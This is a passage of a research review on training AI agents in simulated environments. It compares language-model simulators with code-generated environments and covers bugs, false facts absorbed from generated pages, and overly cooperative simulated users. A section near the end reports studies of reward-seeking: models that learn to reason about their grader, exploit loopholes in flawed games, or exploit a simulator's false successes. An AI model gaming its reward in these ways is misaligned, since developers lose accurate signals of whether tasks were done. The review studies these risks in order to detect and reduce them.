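The saved facts should matter more over many steps. In tests of this, an agent attempted tasks in the simulator, and a program replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. The tests used ALFWorld, the game of household chores, and SciWorld, a text game about science experiments.

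| | ALFWorld, plain prompt | ALFWorld, Trace2Env | SciWorld, plain prompt | SciWorld, Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the simulator | 97% | 88% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Success when replayed in the real game | 3% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Success of an agent playing the real game | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the wrong simulator. In one ALFWorld rollout, the agent tried to "put" a box of tissues somewhere, a command that the real game doesn't accept. The plain simulator reported success and kept treating the box as placed for the rest of the rollout. Trace2Env left the box in the agent's hands, and the agent then found the correct command, "move". Many ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object, so this mistake could explain much of the drop to 3 per cent.

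The SciWorld result is weaker evidence, because the difference is only six tasks out of 40. Nobody has yet trained an agent in Trace2Env, and its worldbook can contain only what can be learned from the recordings.

### Having a model write the program

Another approach is to have a language model write the environment once, as a program. Ordinary code then responds to the agent's actions without calling a language model, and changes persist because every later step reads the same data. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a language model uses recorded calls to personal applications to write Python copies of their tools, which save their state between turns.

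*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates new environments, including the programs on which EnvSimBench is based. A language model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what kind of software each task would need. It then plans the data, rules and tools and writes them as a Python program. One model makes 100 test calls to the program, some of them deliberately invalid, while another inspects the code and the results. Song and colleagues keep a program if at least 85 per cent of the calls behave as expected. This produced 191 environments for about a dollar each, with an average of about 19 tools per environment.

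The language model also fills each environment with data, writes tasks and turns each task into a list of checks on the final state. The reward is the fraction of checks that pass. For example, if the task is to cancel an order and refund the customer, an agent that only cancels the order passes one of two checks and gets a reward of 0.5. The agent can reach the correct final state by any route.

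Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built 1,000 environments with a pipeline called Agent World Model. Starting from 100 popular website names, a language model invents 1,000 applications and ten tasks for each. It then designs a database to support the tasks, fills it with sample records and writes the tools that read and change it. When code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and generating 100 of them costs about 57 dollars.

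Agent World Model still uses a language model to set the reward. Code compares the database before and after the attempt, and GPT-5 judges the attempt from that comparison and the agent's actions. An agent with 8 billion weights scored 65.9 on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, after training with this combination. It scored 60.0 when code alone set the reward, and 55.5 when a language model set it without the database comparison. Wang and colleagues argue that checks written entirely in code wrongly fail some good attempts when the environment malfunctions.

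### Results on outside benchmarks

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B both by imitating about 9,000 rollouts from a larger model and by reinforcement learning in the generated programs. They tested it on the multi-step part of BFCL, the customer-service simulations in Tau-Bench, and the agent tasks of ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark.

| Training | BFCL, multi-step | Tau-Bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
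| None | 28.9 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| Imitation | 37.0 | 41.4 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 42.3 | 63.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 41.9 | 44.8 | 72.5 |

The gains don't seem to depend on the training environments resembling the test. Song and colleagues trained a smaller model on only the half of the environments most similar to BFCL's, and it scored 32.0. Training on the least similar half gave almost the same score.

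Wang and colleagues compared programs with a language-model simulator. They trained some agents in 526 of their environments, and others on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 writing the responses. They also tested the agents that Song and colleagues had released. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the full BFCL, on τ²-bench, a successor to Tau-Bench, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools.

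| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 as simulator | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with agents of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Agent World Model beat the GPT-5 simulator on all three benchmarks at every size, though some margins were small. In the table, it leads on MCP-Universe by 20 solved tasks to 11, out of 179.

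This is good evidence that programs can train better agents than a general-purpose model acting as the environment. It doesn't show how programs compare with a model trained to simulate. In the Qwen Team's OpenClaw tests, such a model was a much better training environment than a general-purpose one.

Wang and colleagues' test covered different things from Song and colleagues', so EnvScaler's fall on BFCL does not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues' results. In Wang and colleagues' test, the EnvScaler agent scored 45.0 on the multi-step questions, slightly above the untrained model's 43.9. Its losses came from questions that need only a single round of calls, where its scores fell from about 59 to about 33.

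EnvScaler did best on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks it started from may overlap with that benchmark. Another likely reason is that τ²-bench requires the agent to talk to a customer, and EnvScaler's imitation data, unlike Agent World Model's tasks, include conversations with a simulated user.

The number of environments also mattered. In tests, the 4-billion-weight agent did much worse after training on only 10 of Agent World Model's environments than it did with no training. Training on 100 improved it greatly, and training on 526 improved it further.

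### Bugs and missing features

An environment written as code responds consistently, but bugs can make its responses wrong. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from each project. The models found at least one bug in 74 and 83 per cent of Agent World Model's environments, and in 83 and 88 per cent of EnvScaler's. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs. More seriously, bugs made 12 to 14 per cent of Agent World Model's tasks and 47 to 57 per cent of EnvScaler's impossible to complete. These figures come from the team that built Agent World Model. Song and colleagues, who built EnvScaler, gave its programs average quality scores above 8.5 in their own review.

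An impossible task teaches the agent nothing useful and can penalise good behaviour. However, as with any hand-written simulator, an engineer can find the faulty line and fix it.

Code that runs without errors may still differ from the software it imitates. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's assumptions about business rules, data and tasks may not match real systems. Neither project compared its programs with a real company's software, a test equivalent to replaying actions in the real ALFWorld. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have good methods for checking whether environments are correct, but have done much less work on whether they are realistic, diverse or complex enough.

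Some situations are also hard to write as code. EnvScaler offers little support for web search, because a program of a few hundred lines can't reproduce the web. It doesn't simulate slow connections or network faults, and it handles only text. Agent World Model leaves out browsing and information retrieval, and it assumes that the user has already logged in, so agents don't learn to respect access limits. It also has no tasks that an agent should refuse. On BFCL's questions that test whether an agent recognises when no available tool fits, the 8-billion-weight agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 after training. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a reward that always encouraged tool use.

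Language-model simulators are good at most of what environments written as code lack, so some researchers combine the two. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes simulated websites that run mostly as code. The program calls a language model only at marked points and checks the model's proposed changes before saving them.

The paper compares this design with three alternatives. The first used only code and never changed the stored data. The second used a language model for every step. It agreed with a reference run on 97.1 per cent of the state, but needed about 18 calls and 22,400 tokens per rollout. The third called the model only at the marked points and did not check its changes. It needed only about 2 calls and 3,600 tokens per rollout, but agreement fell to 88.2 per cent, and 10.7 per cent of the changes broke the website's rules. The 97.1 per cent agreement is far higher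 than the accuracy in EnvSimBench, probably because the environments and scoring methods differ.

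## False facts and bad habits learned from simulated experience

An agent can score higher on real tasks after simulated practice and still have learned things its developers didn't want. It may repeat false facts it read in generated search results, or keep habits that helped only in the simulator. Benchmark scores may not reveal either problem, because benchmarks rarely test for the false facts or count wasted steps.

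### How a false fact reaches the agent's weights

Suppose a simulated search engine generates a page saying that a shoe company opened in 1971, when it opened in 1964. The agent reads the page, mentions 1971 in its reasoning and carries on with its task.

The agent can learn the wrong date if it is trained to predict the text of the page. A rollout is a text in which the agent's words alternate with the environment's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that an agent trained on the environment's words learns to make up page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool. The training loss still falls smoothly, so nothing alerts the developer. The usual remedy is a mask, which multiplies the loss on each token by 1 if the agent wrote it and by 0 if the environment did. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, uses such a mask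 in reinforcement learning. The agent can still read the rows that the database returns, but it isn't trained to predict them.

The mask doesn't cover the agent's own sentence about 1971. The policy gradient raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in a successful attempt, including a false date irrelevant to the final answer. If the simulator also supplied the answer key, 1971 could even be the rewarded answer. ZeroSearch avoids that problem by taking its questions and answers from existing datasets, but its simulator still invents other details in the documents.

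According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a loss on the environment's responses while training agents and roughly doubled the agents' performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Real terminal output is worth learning, but with a simulated terminal, the same loss would directly teach the agent the simulator's mistakes.

### Why the Qwen Team used fictional worlds

The Qwen Team argue that an agent trained with a simulation of a real search engine could learn plausible but made-up facts and later treat them as true. They therefore trained their search agents in invented worlds. In one, the year is 2030 and 430 people have moved to Mars. The simulator writes news articles and population records to match, and automated checks confirm that a search of the real web doesn't turn up the invented facts.

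No true fact corresponds to a claim about a Mars colony in 2030, so learning the claim wouldn't replace one. Invented facts about 2029 smartphones are less separate from real ones, because an agent that remembered the invented ranking could attribute a nonexistent phone to a real company.

There is little evidence that such contamination happens. The Qwen Team cites the risk as a reason for its design but reports no measurement of it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) looks at a different kind of training and studies users' ratings as a way to plant invented facts, such as the existence of an animal called the Wag. Those ratings reward the false statement itself, which reinforces it much more strongly than rewarding an answer that happens to mention it.

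The ZeroSearch agents answered real questions better after training, so any contamination did not outweigh the benefit. But they could search Google during the test, which could have corrected false beliefs. A more direct test would be to ask the agent, without search, about invented facts from the simulator's pages, both before and after training. If the agent repeated more of them after training, it must have learned them from the simulator. Developers who save the generated pages could run this test with little extra work.

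### Opening more pages

The Qwen Team's comparison of simulated and live search shows how a simulator can shape an agent's habits. Both agents started from the same model and trained for 60 steps. The table gives their average number of tool calls per task on WideSearch, the table-filling benchmark.

| | Before training | After simulated search | After live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
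| Pages opened | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less often, but the agent trained on the simulator learned to open more pages, while the agent trained on live search learned to skip them. The simulator kept complete answers out of the short extracts in its search results, so opening pages helped. Real extracts often contained enough information without the full page. After training, the simulator-trained agent made about 7.5 calls per task and the live-search agent made about 5.

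On WideSearch, the extra reading looks like a skill. The tables need many details, and the agent that opened more pages scored 4.7 points higher, though other differences between the simulator and live search may explain part of the gap. For a question such as a shop's opening hours, where the extract usually has the answer, the same habit would waste time and money.

Whether a page is worth opening depends on how often the extract is inadequate. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, opening a page carries a penalty of 0.05, and the page always supplies whatever the extract lacked. Opening it then raises the expected reward if more than 5 per cent of extracts are inadequate. The simulator made nearly all of them inadequate, so the agent had little reason to learn which extracts it could rely on. A simulator that sometimes gave complete extracts and applied a small penalty for each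 call could teach the agent to tell them apart.

Relying on extracts has its own risks. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a test in which an agent searches a small artificial internet and the top result of its first search is a false article with fabricated statistics or invented quotations. The article's details are false too, so the agent has to compare it with other sources rather than just open it. The Qwen Team's fictional worlds are consistent by design, so agents that practise there rarely encounter sources that contradict each other.

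### One model in several roles

A language model can write the tasks, simulate the environment and judge the result. Simia used a single model for both the simulation and the judging. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trains small agents on synthetic tasks, uses language models to simulate the tools and the users, and scores the agents with rubrics.

If one model writes the tasks, simulates the environment and judges the results, the same mistake can affect all three. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that a shop refunds every cancelled order automatically. It writes a task that asks the agent to cancel an order and get the money back. When the agent cancels, the simulated shop replies that it has issued the refund, and the judge gives full marks. The agent never learns to request a refund, so when it cancels an order in the real shop, the customer doesn't get the money back.

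If three independent components each had a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, all three would make it only 0.1 per cent of the time. If a single model does the work of all three, that could rise to as much as 10 per cent. Using different models helps less than this calculation suggests, because they have learned from much of the same text.

Repeating a task doesn't necessarily expose a simulator's mistake. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* records the tool calls and responses for each task so that the same call gets the same response in every attempt. This makes comparisons between attempts fair, but it also repeats any wrong response, so the error doesn't average out, just as a biased reward doesn't.

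*Gecko* (2026) measured how much simulated tool responses mislead a language-model judge. With real tools, the judge accepted 96.7 per cent of successful attempts and rejected 87.5 per cent of failed ones. With simulated tools, it accepted only 91.3 per cent of the successful attempts but still rejected 87.5 per cent of the failed ones.

Failures that the judge accepts matter most when the agent is weak. At the judge's error rates for simulated tools, if an agent succeeds in 10 of every 100 attempts, the judge accepts about 9 of the successes and 11 of the failures, so more than half of the rewards are false. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 12 per cent of the rewards are false. Training can also raise the error rate, as it did in Mao and colleagues' shopping simulator, where the policy learned to exploit false successes.

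### Simulated users

Agents that book trips or handle complaints also need a customer to talk to, and developers often use a general-purpose assistant model for this role. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li and colleagues, reports that this makes agents look better than they are. Naous and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 384,000 real conversations between people and assistants to write the human side. When this model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the agents' success rate fell sharply. The survey attributes the earlier, higher success rate to simulated users that were too cooperative.

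An agent trained with such users may never learn what to do when a customer leaves out the order number or changes their mind. One remedy in the survey is to rewrite precise requests as vague ones. Agents trained this way learned to ask for clarification only when they needed it.

Li and colleagues also point out that researchers usually check simulated users against other simulated users or against a language model's judgement. A better score may then mean only that the agent suits the evaluator. Tests with real people avoid this problem but are rare.

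### Retraining a generator on its own output

Developers could also use generated experience to improve the generator, but each new version may inherit the errors of the last one and add its own. Suppose each round of retraining adds errors in 2 per cent of situations. With no real data, the generator is wrong in about 20 per cent of situations after ten rounds, and the share keeps growing. If real data corrects a tenth of the inherited errors in each round, the share is about 13 per cent after ten rounds and levels off at 20 per cent. If real data corrects half of them, it levels off at 4 per cent.

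SynthER and Dreamer 3 avoid this loop by training their generators only on real data. DreamGym comes closer to the loop because its simulator retrieves some generated steps as examples.

Li and colleagues describe two systems that update both a language-model agent and its simulator. DynaWeb trains the two in the same loop and mixes imagined rollouts with a small share of real expert ones. WebEvolver alternates between fine-tuning the agent and the simulator on successful rollouts, and the improved simulator then generates pages for the agent's next round of practice. This helped the agent keep improving after practice in a fixed simulator had stopped helping.

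These results are encouraging, but both systems keep some access to real environments, so the results don't show what would happen without it. Training a simulator on successes can also make it show false successes more often, as happened with one of the robot video models that Yang and colleagues tested. The survey finds little evidence about joint training outside web agents and lists the stability of such training as a concern.

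### Varied training and reward-seeking

A reward-seeking agent tries to produce whatever its grader will score highly, whether or not the user wants it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

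A simplified calculation shows how a model could learn to reason about its grader. Suppose the model solves each environment with a trick that works only there, but in one attempt in a thousand it instead works out what the grader rewards, which succeeds everywhere. Training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01. Each trick gains only from the updates in its own environment, while reasoning about the grader gains from all of them.

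| Number of environments | Updates per environment | Attempts that reason about the grader, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

*Physics of RL* uses its own toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

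Variety also favors honest general skills, such as reading instructions carefully, which is why developers want many environments. Seeking reward has an advantage over honest work only where the grader's scores don't match success at the task. Generated environments may contain many such mismatches. For example, bugs make some of their tasks impossible, and an agent can earn a reward on an impossible task only if the grader makes a mistake. If one language model judges thousands of environments, learning to produce what that model scores highly also works in all of them.

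Training on thousands of generated environments may therefore encourage reward-seeking, but this is an inference from the framework. Generated environments may also be less varied than one would expect from their number, because the same pipeline often generates them all.

Two related experiments had different results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Both experiments varied the amount of training, not its variety, so neither tests the prediction directly.

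The evidence that models exploit flawed environments is firmer. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports training language models in four small games with loopholes, including one in which the model evaluates itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other situations. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on realistic scenarios, designed to reward traits such as concern for human welfare, into a model's ordinary training. The model did better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception.

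### Checks

The most basic check is to test the agent on real tasks that weren't in its training. The Qwen Team did this, and they say it eliminates the concern that their tool-use agents had merely exploited the simulator or picked up leaked answers. The test does show that the gains carried over to real software, but it can't detect a false belief that no task covers, and a score based only on success doesn't reflect unnecessary calls. Developers therefore also need to count tool calls and quiz the agent without its tools.

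Evaluators can also change the test conditions to find habits that work only in a tidy simulator. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) puts typos in users' requests, rewords tool descriptions, adds irrelevant tools and makes some tool calls fail temporarily.

Fine-tuning in the real environment, the last training stage for DreamGym's best agents, can both reveal and correct some habits. In the Qwen Team's experiment, 60 training steps with live search cut page openings from 2.5 to 1.5 per task. A similar period after simulated training might remove excess page openings, though it might also remove useful ones.

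Fine-tuning on real experience may not correct everything an agent learned in simulation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If a real website shares its most noticeable features with a simulated one, a habit learned in simulation could return in situations that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

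Using one model to write tasks and another to judge results reduces the risk of shared mistakes. When success can be defined exactly, such as a refund recorded in a database, checking it with code reduces the risk further, although a language model may have written that code under the same wrong assumption. Replaying some of the agent's actions in the real environment, as Mao and colleagues did, doesn't depend on any model's assumptions, but it is practical only when the actions are safe and easy to undo.
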